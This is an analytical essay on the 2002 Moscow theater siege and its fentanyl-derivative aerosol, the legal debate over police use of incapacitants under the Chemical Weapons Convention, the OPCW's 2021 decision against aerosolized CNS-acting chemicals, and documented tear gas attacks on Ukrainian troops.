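The Chemical Weapons Convention settled much of the argument about tear gas in war, but it left open which other chemicals police may use. In October 2002 Russian security forces used an incapacitant to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theater, and about 125 hostages died. Most governments said nothing about whether the convention's law-enforcement exemption covered this use.

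### The siege and the rescue

On the evening of October 23, 2002, more than 40 Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theater during a performance of the musical *Nord-Ost*. They held more than 900 people at gunpoint, placed explosives around the auditorium and seated 18 suicide bombers among the audience. They wanted Russian troops out of Chechnya. Much of the public record of the siege comes from *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in a case brought by 64 survivors and relatives of victims.

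Over the next two days the hostage-takers let journalists and politicians in to talk, released some of the hostages, including groups of children, and shot several people. Government experts later concluded that if all the bombs had gone off together, they would have killed or seriously injured most people in the auditorium. The victims' lawyers replied that the same experts had put the chance of a chain reaction at 14 percent or less.

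Between 5:00 and 5:30 a.m. on October 26, the security forces released a narcotic aerosol into the auditorium. Survivors in Fox Business' *Lethal chemical now used as a drug haunts theater hostages* recalled a dense white cloud that didn't make anyone choke. People fell into what looked like a deep sleep. Some of the gunmen stayed awake long enough to shoot, apparently at the windows, but none set off the bombs. Within about ten minutes, most people were unconscious. Special forces then stormed the building and killed 40 hostage-takers, shooting most of the suicide bombers while they were unconscious.

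The authorities had spent two days preparing for an explosion. They brought in surgeons, cleared hospital beds and parked bulldozers and cranes near the theater, where the machines later got in the way of ambulances. Most of the doctors and rescue workers did not know about the plan to use gas, and the court thought the FSB, the security service in charge, had probably not told them until the evacuation was almost over.

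The mass evacuation began around 7 a.m., at least an hour and twenty minutes after the release. Rescuers laid many of the unconscious on their backs, a position in which they could choke on their tongues or vomit. One paramedic rode to the hospital in a city bus with 22 hostages and no drugs or equipment, and the bus stopped at every red light. One hospital admitted 213 patients within half an hour, while the hospital next to the theater took in far fewer than it had prepared for. Doctors recognized the symptoms of opioid poisoning and gave naloxone, the standard antidote, but some ran short. For 58 of the dead, the forensic reports contain no information about medical help.

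### Counting the dead

Press reports in the first days put the number of dead hostages at 115 to 117, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Uses Opiate-Based Gas on Militants*. Moscow's health department counted 120 in November. By the end of the year investigators had counted 129, including three who had died of gunshot wounds. In October 2003 prosecutors attributed 125 deaths to the storming of the theater and five earlier ones to the hostage-takers, for a total of 130.

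Later writers used different versions of these figures. The British government chemists Riches, Read and colleagues report in *Analysis of Clothing and Urine from Moscow Theatre Siege Casualties Reveals Carfentanil* (2012) that 129 hostages died, 125 from the aerosol and poor medical care and two from gunshots, which leaves two deaths unexplained. The law professor David Fidler writes in *The meaning of Moscow* (2005) that the drug killed about 130.

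The prosecutors' figure of 125 is probably the best count of deaths that followed the gas. Early counts missed people who died later or whose deaths officials had not yet recorded. Some totals include people whom the hostage-takers shot, three of whom had entered the building during the siege. Hospitals and morgues often failed to note when and why someone had died.

Fidler points out that about 16 percent of the hostages died, more than twice the fatality rate of the "lethal" chemical weapons of the First World War. The comparison is not quite fair, because many soldiers in that war had masks and were in the open air, while the hostages were weak from three days of captivity and were in a closed room. Still, it shows that the label "non-lethal" is a poor guide to what a chemical will do.

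Russian officials disagreed about the cause of the deaths. The head of Moscow's health department announced that gas had killed all but one of the hostages who died in the raid. A year later prosecutors denied that the gas was a direct cause and blamed its combination with stress, thirst, lack of sleep, stale air and immobility. The European Court of Human Rights found it "difficult to accept" that this explained all of the deaths. Nobody had died of those conditions during three days of captivity, and then 125 people of different ages and states of health died almost at once. The court concluded that the gas was a primary cause of a large number of the deaths.

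### Identifying the agent

For four days the Russian government would not name the chemical. Foreign embassies asked what it was so that doctors could treat their citizens, but got no answer, according to Riches and colleagues. On October 30 the health minister, Yuri Shevchenko, said it was based on fentanyl, an opioid painkiller and anesthetic.

Shevchenko also denied any breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but reports of the denial differ. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that the troops had used no chemical that could "fall within" the convention. That would be wrong, since the treaty's definition of a toxic chemical plainly includes sedatives. Riches and colleagues report that he said the troops had used nothing the convention prohibits. That claim is easier to defend, but only if the law-enforcement exemption covers such drugs.

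Wax, Becker and Curry's *Unexpected "gas" casualties in Moscow* (2003) concluded that the available evidence strongly suggested the gas was a mixture of a potent fentanyl derivative, such as carfentanil, and an inhaled anesthetic, such as halothane. In November 2003 the FSB told investigators that it had used a "special mixture" based on fentanyl derivatives, but refused to tell them more, citing national security.

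The best physical evidence comes from Riches and colleagues, who worked at Porton Down, the British defense laboratory. Two days after the storming, they received clothing and blood from two British survivors. They found traces of two fentanyl derivatives on one survivor's shirt. One was carfentanil, which veterinarians use to tranquilize large animals and which is not approved for people. The other was remifentanil, a short-acting surgical anesthetic. They also found norcarfentanil, which the body probably makes from carfentanil, in urine that a third survivor gave five days after the siege.

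The shirt is strong evidence that both drugs were in the aerosol, but the chemists could not tell in what proportions they had been mixed. They found nothing in blood drawn 12 and 19 hours after the release, and could not confirm the shirt result with an independent method. They also searched only for fentanyl-type drugs, so their results do not show whether the aerosol also contained another anesthetic. They dismissed an early theory that the aerosol was plain fentanyl mixed with halothane, because those chemicals are too weak.

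Both drugs that Riches and colleagues found have narrow safety margins, so a dose slightly larger than the effective one can stop a person's breathing. They thought it highly improbable that any chemical could reliably disable opponents in a tactical setting without killing a substantial number of people. Mark Wheelis, an American microbiologist whom one of the relatives hired as an expert, told the European court that the authorities should have expected significant numbers of deaths, but he expressly declined to judge whether using the drug had been wise.

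The victims' lawyers also told the court that during a hostage crisis in Peru in 1997, the Peruvian authorities had asked the United States about using a fentanyl-based gas. The lawyers said the Americans had advised against it because 400 hostages would need 1,000 doctors on hand. Peru did not use the gas. The court recorded this account without ruling on whether it was true. If it is, at least two governments had considered using such a gas five years before the Moscow siege and concluded that the medical problem was unmanageable.

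### Which chemicals may the police use?

Fidler reports that most experts classed the Moscow operation as law enforcement because Russia was responding to a violent crime on its own territory. They disagreed about which chemicals the law enforcement exemption allows.

On the narrow reading, police may use only chemicals with the properties of riot-control agents. Abram Chayes and Matthew Meselson argued for this reading in 1997, as did Walter Krutzsch, co-author of a commentary on the treaty, in 2003. Supporters can point out that Article II(9)(d) gives only one example of law enforcement, domestic riot control, and that riot-control agents are the only policing chemicals the treaty defines. Article III also requires members to declare which chemicals they hold for riot control, but not which they hold for other police uses. It would be strange if governments had to declare their tear gas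 but not much more dangerous drugs. An opioid that leaves people in a coma is not a riot-control agent, so on this reading Russia broke the treaty.

On the broad reading, police may use any toxic chemical as long as its type and quantity suit the purpose. Fidler defends this reading with four arguments.

His simplest argument is that some countries execute prisoners by lethal injection, which is a form of law enforcement, using chemicals that are not riot-control agents. Chayes, Meselson and Krutzsch all accepted this as an exception. It proves that the exemption covers more than tear gas, but not that it covers gassing a theater full of people, because an executioner gives a known dose to one person.

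Fidler's second argument is based on the wording of Article II(1)(a), which exempts some toxic chemicals from the definition of chemical weapons. The exemption refers to "toxic chemicals" and does not mention riot-control agents. If the drafters had wanted to limit the police to tear gas, they could easily have written that.

The third argument concerns the treaty's three schedules of chemicals, which by definition include no riot-control agents. The treaty restricts chemicals on Schedule 1, the most dangerous, to research, medical, pharmaceutical and protective purposes, which rules out policing. It does not restrict chemicals on Schedules 2 and 3 in this way. Fidler infers that police may use some of them, and so are not limited to riot-control agents. But the drafters may not have been thinking about police when they wrote the inspection rules.

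Fidler's final argument rests on how governments acted. Under international law, the way members apply a treaty can help to show what it means. Russia used a chemical other than a riot-control agent, and the other members acquiesced. Fidler acknowledges that a single incident cannot settle the matter. Still, creep could work through the law itself in this way, because lawyers can later cite other governments' silence.

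The arguments based on the treaty's wording are stronger than the argument based on governments' silence, because they had reasons to keep quiet that were unrelated to the treaty's meaning.

Fidler argued that the broad reading leaves no gaping loophole, because the rule on types and quantities, read together with human rights law, sharply limits what police may do. If they cannot control either the dose each person receives or the conditions of exposure, they may use the drug only in an extreme emergency, when lives are in immediate danger and milder methods have failed. They must also take every precaution and have medical help ready. He considered the siege such an emergency. He would almost never allow police to drug people already in custody, except to stop immediate violence or a suicide attempt.

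He also limited where the exemption applies. A state may enforce its laws on its own territory, and its soldiers may do some police work abroad, such as controlling crowds in occupied territory or on a peacekeeping mission. Soldiers may not use toxic chemicals against enemy fighters, or against insurgents who control territory and mount sustained military operations. By this test, a drug that was lawful against Chechen fighters in a Moscow theater might be a banned chemical weapon if used against the same fighters in Chechnya.

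Fidler's limits are sensible but hard to enforce when a government keeps its chemicals secret. Other members could not check whether the type and quantity suited the purpose in Moscow, because Russia never disclosed either. Under the narrow reading, an inspector would need to know only whether the chemical was a riot-control agent. Fidler's reading also leaves some room for expansion, because he conceded that troops doing police work abroad might, in an extreme case, be allowed to use chemicals other than riot-control agents, though he noted that no member had ever claimed this right.

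### What the European court decided

The European Court of Human Rights ruled in December 2011 on whether Russia had violated the right to life under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court did not mention the Chemical Weapons Convention in its reasoning, so the judgment does not settle which reading of the exemption is correct.

The judges unanimously found no violation in the decision to storm the theater or to use the gas. They accepted that the authorities had good reason to fear a massacre and had to act quickly, in a building they did not control. The court therefore gave them more leeway in the military side of the operation than they would have had under the usual test, which requires lethal force to be "absolutely necessary."

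The victims' lawyers argued that the gas was an indiscriminate weapon, since both hostages and hostage-takers breathed it. In an earlier case the court had condemned Russia for using heavy bombs against fighters in a village full of civilians. But the judges said the gas was not supposed to kill and left the hostages "a high chance of survival," which depended on how well the authorities carried out the rescue. They also accepted that the gas had made an explosion less likely. Russian law did not specify which weapons the security forces could use or when, and in a more routine police operation that vagueness might have been a violation in itself. The court excused it because the crisis was exceptional.

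The European Court of Human Rights judged the rescue more strictly than the use of the gas, because the authorities had about two days to plan it and controlled the area outside the theater. It found that they had violated the right to life through poor coordination, a late start to the evacuation, a lack of treatment and equipment on the spot, and the failure to share information. The judges accepted that the FSB might have kept the gas secret beforehand for fear of a leak, but saw no reason it could not have told the medics just before the release or immediately afterwards.

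The court found another violation in the official investigation. Prosecutors had looked mainly at the terrorists, the FSB had never told them the gas's formula, and FSB officers had sat on the investigating team. The crisis center's working papers had all been destroyed, and the government did not explain when or why. The court awarded the victims between 8,800 and 66,000 euros each.

The court's two main findings are in some tension. It approved the gas partly because the hostages' survival depended on the rescue, and then found that the rescue had been badly planned. If a chemical is safe enough only when hundreds of people get prompt medical care, the decision to use it is hard to separate from the decision whether to provide that care. But the judges were comparing the gas with the likely alternatives, which were an assault without it or waiting while the hostages grew weaker. Fidler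 reports that advocates of such weapons made the same comparison and argued that conventional force alone would not have saved most of the hostages. Nobody can test that claim, though more than 700 hostages survived.

### Did Moscow set a precedent?

American officials reacted mildly. According to Democracy Now!'s *Russia Refuses to Identify the Narcotic* (2002), they said within days that they were confident Russia had not used an illegal nerve gas. Senior officials and outside experts added that the agent probably resembled nonlethal weapons the United States was studying for soldiers and police. That research may have made the United States reluctant to complain, much as its use of tear gas in Vietnam may have discouraged it from objecting to the use of lethal gas in Yemen.

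Other governments had reasons not to complain. The operation took place inside Russia, just over a year after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its purpose was to save hostages. The treaty's wording also gave Russia a respectable defense. The treaty's members held their first review conference in the spring of 2003, an obvious occasion to say what the exemption covers, but they did not address the question. In 2004, Wheelis wrote that most analysts considered the use legal.

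The siege therefore became a weak legal precedent. Its influence on what governments later did is harder to find. Riches and colleagues mention one further reported use of an incapacitant, during an attack by armed separatists on the Russian town of Nalchik in October 2005. Special forces reportedly used a "narcotic agent" on some of the separatists, who were holding two women hostage in a shop, and revived the women with an antidote. If the report is accurate, Russia repeated what it had done in Moscow, in the same kind of emergency but on a much smaller scale. It did not extend the practice to the battlefield or to ordinary policing.

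Several research programs that people might attribute to the siege began before it. A former director of a Russian military chemical institute discussed carfentanil in a book published in English in 1994. The Pentagon had had a directorate for non-lethal weapons since 1996. The U.S. National Research Council urged the Navy to do more with such weapons in a report that journalists received on November 4, 2002, as the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, noted at the time. That was nine days after the storming, too soon for the siege to have inspired the report.

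The siege seems to have made chemical weapons of this kind less attractive in some circles. In 1999 a task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, had suggested that changing a treaty might sometimes improve American security. In 2004 a second task force opposed any amendment or reinterpretation of the Chemical Weapons Convention for the sake of non-lethal weapons. It feared that other countries would take advantage of such a change to develop better lethal agents, and that the controversy would discredit non-lethal weapons in general. Fidler saw this as part of a "sea change" after the siege, though he wasn't sure it would last. The American debate over Iraq may also have contributed to the shift. Some advocates still wanted to revisit the ban.

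The evidence for creep is thus much weaker here than in Vietnam, where one use of tear gas led to another within months. This conclusion is less certain because governments that develop incapacitants rarely announce it. The silence of the treaty's members did clearer damage to the rule itself, by leaving every government free to choose its own reading. Michael Crowley, a researcher on non-lethal weapons who surveyed state practice in 2015, concluded that international law severely constrains and arguably prohibits the use of incapacitants for law enforcement. But he found that parts of the law were still in dispute, and the treaty's members did not make a decision on the matter until 2021.

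## The 2021 decision against aerosolized incapacitants in policing

The members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took no common position on whether police may use incapacitants until December 2021, 19 years after the Moscow siege. They adopted the position by a vote, and Russia voted against it.

### Research in the meantime

Several governments went on studying these chemicals. *Brain Waves Module 3* (2012), by the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, found signs of interest in Russia, the United States, the Czech Republic and China. Its working group relied mainly on published material, so countries that publish little may have done more than it found.

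At a conference on non-lethal weapons in May 2005, Russian researchers presented a paper on using incapacitants against hostage-takers in buildings. They acknowledged that a dose strong enough to stop the hostage-takers would probably also poison and kill hostages. They considered this acceptable if the authorities had no other option, and called for more research.

The US Army had ended its program on incapacitants when the United States signed the convention in 1993, but the National Institute of Justice, which funds research for police forces, kept paying for such work. In November 1997 Navy lawyers interpreted the convention in a way that justified military research too. A team at Pennsylvania State University reviewed sedatives and other drugs in 2000 and generally favored developing them as weapons. After a panel discussion in 2007, the institute gave the university a grant to explore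 the idea. But a 2008 study for the Defense Intelligence Agency warned that a few enemy operators with such weapons could incapacitate a larger American force and then kill or capture it.

The Czech army had funded research on combinations of sedatives since about 2000, ostensibly for the police. In Britain, the Northern Ireland Office considered "calmatives" for policing in 2004 and in effect rejected them, partly because officers would not know the medical histories of the people exposed and would have to care for them immediately. The Royal Society noticed that the British government seemed to have changed its reading of the law-enforcement exemption, and asked the government to publish its reasons.

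Much of this work began before 2002, so the siege cannot have prompted it. But an army that pays for a police weapon gains knowledge it could use in war, and the Royal Society warned that police programs could hide military ones. Statewatch's *Down the slippery slope* quotes a 2014 survey of the open literature by Michael Crowley and Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford. It found that the scientists involved worked either in state institutions linked mainly to defense, security or policing, or in civilian institutions that such bodies funded or controlled. The same research can have medical uses, and the University of Bradford's *Report shines spotlight on incapacitating chemical agent weapons* mentions the opposite risk, that outsiders may misread its purpose.

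### Why doctors doubt that a safe agent is possible

In 2007 the British Medical Association concluded that no chemical could incapacitate people in a tactical situation without some risk of death, and that none was likely to in the foreseeable future. Crowley and Dando (2024), in *Central Nervous System-Acting Chemical Agent (CNSAC) Weapons*, quote the association's view that it is almost impossible to get "the right agent to the right people in the right dose." In 2012 the Royal Society reached much the same conclusion, although it thought medical drugs were becoming steadily more precise.

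An anesthetist chooses a dose for one patient and adjusts it while watching the patient's breathing. Police who release an aerosol into a crowded room can do none of this. The people inside differ in age, weight and health, and the chemical does not spread evenly, so a release that sedates one person may stop another's breathing. Some of those who collapse will also end up with blocked airways. A better drug might reduce deaths, but police still could not control the dose each person received.

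Tear gas is less dangerous in this respect because people try to get away from it. The OPCW's *Aerosolisation of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals for Law Enforcement Purposes* (2018), a joint paper by 42 member states, quotes a Swiss summary that riot-control agents make people run away, whereas incapacitants make them fall down. Someone who has fallen down keeps breathing in the chemical, so the dose continues to rise.

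The International Committee of the Red Cross added a tactical objection in *Toxic Chemicals as Weapons for Law Enforcement* (2012). An incapacitant takes at least several minutes to disable everyone, which leaves gunmen time to shoot. The gunmen may also have masks or antidotes that their hostages lack.

None of this proves that an incapacitant would kill more people than the alternatives in a particular siege. The Russian researchers of 2005 accepted the medical point and still wanted the weapon. The case for a general ban therefore depends heavily on what else allowing incapacitants might lead to.

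### The Red Cross position

The ICRC thought that allowing these weapons in policing would make chemical warfare more likely. In its scenario, special forces or soldiers acquire an incapacitant for police operations, then want to use it for police work during an armed conflict, and perhaps eventually for the fighting itself. Crowley and Dando expect a similar spread within a country, from an antiterrorist unit to other police, security and military forces.

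The Red Cross considered whether governments could agree on which chemicals, quantities and delivery systems to allow. It doubted this would work, because no technical line separates incapacitants from the lethal agents of past wars. This is Schelling's problem again, since a rule that permits some of these chemicals has no obvious stopping place.

In February 2013 the ICRC called on all states to limit the toxic chemicals their police use as weapons to riot-control agents, to put this limit into national law and, until then, to declare a moratorium on developing others for police use. In a statement to the treaty's review conference that year, it said that the negotiators had not envisaged police using other toxic chemicals as weapons, and that such use would undermine the treaty's purpose.

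The Red Cross was making a forecast, and it gave no example of a country that had gone from using incapacitants in policing to using them in war. The spread of tear gas in Vietnam gives the forecast some support. But tear gas is also a toxic chemical that soldiers might be tempted to use, and the Red Cross accepts it in policing, largely because the practice is so old. The category that includes tear gas, riot-control agents, is also somewhat unclear in practice. In 2014 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board found that only 17 of the 59 chemicals that members had declared as riot-control agents met the treaty's definition.

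### From a Swiss paper to a vote

Switzerland first formally raised the use of aerosolized incapacitants in law enforcement at the OPCW in 2008, as its ambassador later recalled (Walker-Nederkoorn (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Heinz Walker-Nederkoorn*). Australia joined Switzerland in leading the campaign against this use in 2014. In 2015, 23 countries backed a joint paper, and by 2018 the group had grown to 42, including the United States. Russia replied that year that the Chemical Weapons Convention did not regulate the use of these aerosols for law enforcement at all.

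The campaigners then drafted a formal decision. The OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller body that prepares decisions for the full membership, postponed the matter in March 2020, according to a set of slides by Dando (2020). A year later the council adopted the text by vote and recommended it to the annual conference of all members.

On December 1, 2021, the conference voted 85 to 10 in favor, with 33 abstentions, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Twenty-Sixth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2021). Belarus, Bolivia, Cambodia, China, Iran, Laos, Nicaragua, Russia, Tajikistan and Zimbabwe voted against. India, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa were among those abstaining. The supporters were a large majority of the states voting yes or no, but fewer than half of the OPCW's 193 members (OPCW, 2021).

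The United States and the Czech Republic voted in favor, despite their earlier research. By Russia's own account, American officials had said since 2013 that the United States did not develop, produce, stockpile or use incapacitating chemicals. The Collective Security Treaty Organization, or CSTO (2021), a Russian-led military alliance, had criticized the proposal that April, but three of its six members, Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, abstained from the vote.

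### What the conference decided

The OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021) states that using these chemicals as aerosols is "understood to be inconsistent" with law enforcement as a permitted purpose. Because the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, the decision removes the only permitted purpose that a police force could plausibly claim for these aerosols. It also notes that munitions and devices specifically designed to harm people with these chemicals are chemical weapons, which the treaty forbids anyone to use.

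The conference gave medical and technical reasons, citing the Scientific Advisory Board's findings that these chemicals are not riot-control agents, that they can have a very low safety margin as aerosols, and that police use of them had caused deaths and permanent harm. The decision does not name Russia or Moscow, although the Arms Control Association's *Arias Appointed for Second Term at OPCW* identifies the Moscow theater siege as the only large-scale use up to then.

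The decision is narrower than what the Red Cross wanted. The conference ruled out one method, the aerosol release Russia had used, but did not say that police may use only riot-control agents. It left unsettled the debate among lawyers since the siege over two readings of the exemption. It also based its conclusion on the current state of science and asked the board to keep reviewing the subject, which leaves room to reconsider if a much safer chemical appears. France voted in favor but wanted room for such developments, and it encouraged further talks to bring the two sides closer (*Statement by the Delegation of the French Republic to the OPCW*, 2021).

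### The objections

Russia set out its case in *Questions and Answers Regarding the Proposal to Prohibit the Aerosolised Use* (2021). Its main substantive objection was that nobody had defined "CNS-acting chemicals" or listed them. It argued that almost anything that affects the body also involves the central nervous system, so governments could stretch the term to accuse one another. It wanted agreed definitions and a list of chemicals first, and then a formal amendment.

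The complaint about definitions is reasonable. Crowley and Dando, who support the decision, also want a definition and an indicative list. But a government could evade a closed list by developing something that was not on it.

Russia's warnings about industry are weaker. Its ambassador, Alexander Shulgin, told TASS after the vote that about 10,000 such substances were in use in agriculture, pharmaceuticals and other fields. But the conference stated that its decision did not address other permitted purposes, so hospitals and drug companies can keep using them.

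The Russian paper also defended the weapon itself, asserting that police have no alternative to an inhaled chemical when they must stop terrorists quickly and reversibly. Citing the Scientific Advisory Board, it noted that even pepper spray had led to 19 deaths when people panicked in a crowded nightclub, so how police use a chemical matters as well as which one they use. That is true, but the dose problem remains however carefully police use an incapacitant. Elsewhere the paper argued that Western research into incapacitants for policing contradicted the convention, because the treaty counts them as toxic chemicals. But if the treaty leaves police free to use incapacitants, it is hard to see how research into that use could contradict it.

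The opponents also objected on procedure, arguing that the sponsors were in effect amending the treaty. Shulgin (2021), in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador A.V. Shulgin*, said that amendments require full consensus under Article XV, and asked members to consider "what a slippery slope" the sponsors were taking them down. Iran's *Joint Statement on behalf of 4 Delegations* (2021), made with China, Russia and Syria, called the decision *ultra vires* (beyond the conference's powers) and denied that it had any legal effect. Russia called the decision "yet another illegitimate decision" in a speech that the OPCW (2022) later circulated.

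The sponsors answered that they were only clarifying what the treaty already meant, and Walker-Nederkoorn insisted that the decision created no new obligations. The decision cites a treaty provision that lets the conference decide any matter the council brings to it. If the sponsors are right, using such an aerosol in 2002 was arguably already a breach, though the decision relies on current science and so doesn't settle the question.

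The CSTO's complaint that there had been no substantial prior discussion is unconvincing after 13 years of papers and meetings. The four governments had better grounds for suspecting political motives, though such motives would not by themselves make the sponsors' reading of the treaty wrong. The US government's compliance report, reproduced by Iran Watch, describes the effort as partly a direct response to concerns that Iran and Russia were pursuing these chemicals for offensive purposes. After the vote, the State Department said that countries could no longer hide such work behind law enforcement, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*.

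### What remains open

The decision's legal force is uncertain because an interpretation of a treaty carries the most weight in international law when all the parties share it, and some parties reject this one. They include the states whose conduct most worried the decision's sponsors.

The wording also leaves gaps, as Crowley and Dando point out. "Aerosolised" does not cover gases or drugs that police deliver by dart, so a government that used halothane, an anesthetic inhaled as a vapor, might claim that the decision does not apply. The phrase "specifically designed" may exclude general-purpose equipment. The decision also does not cover chemicals that act mainly outside the central nervous system. A government that exploited one of these gaps would still have to satisfy the treaty's general rule on types and quantities, but it could revive the old argument about what that rule allows.

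The conference also did not set up a way to check compliance. Members must declare and destroy any chemical weapons they hold, but a government that rejects the decision will not count its aerosolized incapacitants as chemical weapons. In its 2022 report, the Scientific Advisory Board noted that the decision did not cover gases and recommended a temporary working group on incapacitants. In November 2024, Crowley and Dando were still urging the OPCW's director-general to set up the group, and they found no clear process for carrying out the decision. They thought that only a few countries possessed or used such weapons.

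A more recent dispute concerns epibatidine, a toxin that acts on the nervous system. In its March 2026 *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*, the UK government welcomed the director-general's confirmation that the treaty covers epibatidine and pressed Russia to answer formal questions. Britain did not describe an aerosol or a police operation, so the dispute is not a clear test of the 2021 decision.

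### Creep and repair

The Moscow siege only partly fits the theory of threshold creep. Russia took a gray-zone step, other governments let it pass, and the uncertainty lasted 19 years. Yet the practice did not spread the way tear gas had in Vietnam, and two countries that had funded research on incapacitants later voted against their use as aerosols. The deaths in the theater probably helped the campaigners, since they were the best evidence that the medical objections were sound.

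The vote mainly weakened the argument, which Fidler made after 2002, that the other members had acquiesced in Russia's reading of the treaty by staying silent. That argument is now much harder to make because 85 of them have rejected the reading on the record. Russia conceded nothing, however, and its opposition is now explicit. If its forces used an incapacitant in another siege, Russia would probably make the same legal claim as before, but other governments could cite an agreed text against it.

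## Tear gas on the battlefield in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention has banned tear gas as a method of warfare since 1997. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022, has tested that ban more severely than anything before it. Ukraine says that by November 2026 it had recorded about 14,000 incidents in which Russian forces used tear gas or other toxic chemicals against its soldiers. The OPCW has confirmed tear gas in samples from five incidents.

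### Ukraine's count

Ukraine has few records from 2022. Its armed forces, defense ministry and security service began documenting incidents systematically in 2023, according to the *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 110th session*, from Ukraine's Permanent Representation to the OPCW. UNN's *MFA calls on partners to take decisive action* gives the total for October 2024. Later totals come from the 110th-session statement, the Permanent Representation's *Statement by the Delegation of Ukraine at the 111th session* (2026) and Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026).

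| Date of count | Incidents so far | Rough monthly average since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | over 4,600 | 220 (from February 2023) |
| September 2025 | over 10,950 | 580 |
| March 2026 | over 12,500 | 260 |
| November 2026 | about 14,000 | 190 |

The averages are approximate because Ukraine rounds its totals, but they suggest that the pace peaked in 2025 and then slowed. Ukraine's General Staff counted 888 incidents in May 2025, according to Ukrinform's *Russia’s 888 chemical attacks in single month exposed*. Some of the early rise probably came from better record-keeping. The later slowdown could mean fewer attacks or fewer reports.

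By September 2025, 2,862 Ukrainian soldiers had sought medical care for symptoms of exposure. The November 2026 figure of about 3,000 is not directly comparable, because it counts incidents in which troops needed medical attention, not individual soldiers.

These figures come from one side in the war, and the Ukrainian mission acknowledges that the vast majority of recorded cases involve munitions of unspecified types. Soldiers who smell something acrid during a bombardment can't always tell tear gas from smoke, so some reports are probably mistaken. Other attacks must have gone unrecorded.

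### What the OPCW confirmed

Ukraine asked the OPCW for help with a handful of incidents, and the OPCW sent experts on technical assistance visits. Ukrainian investigators had already collected samples. The experts checked the chain of custody, the record of who held each sample and when. They also examined photographs and videos, interviewed witnesses in private and sent the samples to two laboratories, which analyzed them separately.

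The OPCW (2024) released its first report on November 18, 2024. On September 20, border guards near the village of Illinka, in the Dnipropetrovsk region, heard a drone and then something land in their trench. The soldier who went to look noticed a pungent smell and left at once. His eyes watered for about five minutes and his nose was congested for about twenty. The experts received a spent grenade and two soil samples. Both laboratories that tested them found the tear gas CS in the grenade and in the soil next to it, and one found a trace in soil ten meters away.

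In February 2025 the OPCW (2025) reported on three incidents from October 2024, two at the same post near Illinka and one near the village of Mariivka. This time there were nine samples, and the laboratories found CS or closely related chemicals in all four grenades and in soil and vegetation beside them. For comparison, the investigators had also cut vegetation 20 meters from one grenade, and it contained no relevant chemicals. The experts noted that they could not confirm that a witness had taken his photograph of a grenade on the day of the incident. In March the OPCW (2025) issued a correction because one laboratory had found CS itself in a soil sample, not only a chemical that CS breaks down into.

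The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit* (2025), released in June, describes a failed drone attack on the Mariivka position on February 28, 2025. Guards there intercepted the approaching drone's video signal, and one of them recognized in the footage the power lines that cross the Dnieper between their position and the Russian-held Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. The head of the group fired at the drone, and it came down with two grenades about 50 meters from their dugout. The seven samples included both grenades and the remains of the drone. The laboratories found CS in the grenades or on the ground around them, and a very small amount on the drone's frame.

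The three reports are good evidence that somebody dropped CS on Ukrainian soldiers. But all five incidents took place at two positions on one stretch of the front, so the reports do not show how common such attacks were elsewhere. They also do not identify who dropped it. For the first report, the OPCW did not try to identify where the chemical came from, as it stressed at the time in an AFP story carried by SpaceWar. Ukrainian officials and news agencies have often claimed more than the reports show. After the third report, Ukrinform incorrectly wrote that the OPCW had confirmed systematic Russian use.

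In a statement on the second report, the OPCW (2025) also said that riot-control agents are considered chemical weapons if anyone uses them as a method of warfare. The statement is not a decision by the treaty's members, but the OPCW now sides with Abram Chayes and his colleagues against Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador, in an old legal dispute over this point.

### Driving soldiers out of cover

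The soldier at Illinka recovered within half an hour. Tear gas in a trench is dangerous mainly because it can leave soldiers exposed to other weapons. When the United States accused Russia of using chemicals in May 2024, the State Department said Russian commanders probably wanted to "dislodge Ukrainian forces from fortified positions" (quoted in the South China Morning Post's *Ukraine war*). The Ukrainian mission described the same purpose in March 2026. Fenbert (2026) reports in *Over 30 countries demand Russia stop using chemical agents* that Russian troops have allegedly thrown gas grenades into shelters to force soldiers out, then attacked them with conventional weapons.

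One incident the OPCW examined shows how this can work. Heavy shelling of the post near Illinka began early on the morning of October 12, 2024. At about six in the evening, a drone dropped something near a dugout, and a guard went out to see whether it had started a fire. He smelled something like pepper, and his nose and eyes began to burn. He gave the alarm, everyone put on masks, and the group left by another exit, taking an outside passage to a second dugout. They reached it, but the gas had driven them into the open on a day of intense shelling.

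American troops used CS against bunkers in Vietnam in much the same way. American officials defended that use as humanitarian, but this defense is much harder to make here because the grenades in these incidents fell on military positions, not on fighters hiding among civilians. The exceptions that the United States still claims, for rescues, riots and other defensive situations, would not cover these attacks either. Russia denies using gas as a weapon at all, so it does not offer the possible defense that gas gives soldiers a chance to surrender instead of dying in a collapsed dugout.

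### Who dropped the grenades

Since the OPCW had not named a user, Ukraine investigated the first Illinka incident itself. The OPCW circulated the results to all its members on November 17, 2026. Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine Has Evidence of Russian Tear Gas Attacks. What Happens Next?* (2026) gives the fullest account. The investigators concluded that Russian forces had dropped the grenade, based on physical evidence and digital material, including a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel that showed a tear-gas grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. The OPCW found that the investigators had met its standards for collecting and handling evidence, but it made no finding of its own about who was responsible. Meduza, citing the Associated Press, called the investigation the first to link the use of CS to the Russian military.

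Two days later Ukrainian prosecutors named the commander of a Russian air assault regiment as a suspect. They allege that troops acting on his orders dropped at least seven chemical grenades on the same border guard detachment between September 2024 and January 2025. As Meanwhile in Ukraine points out, a notice of suspicion is not a conviction, and he may never stand trial in person.

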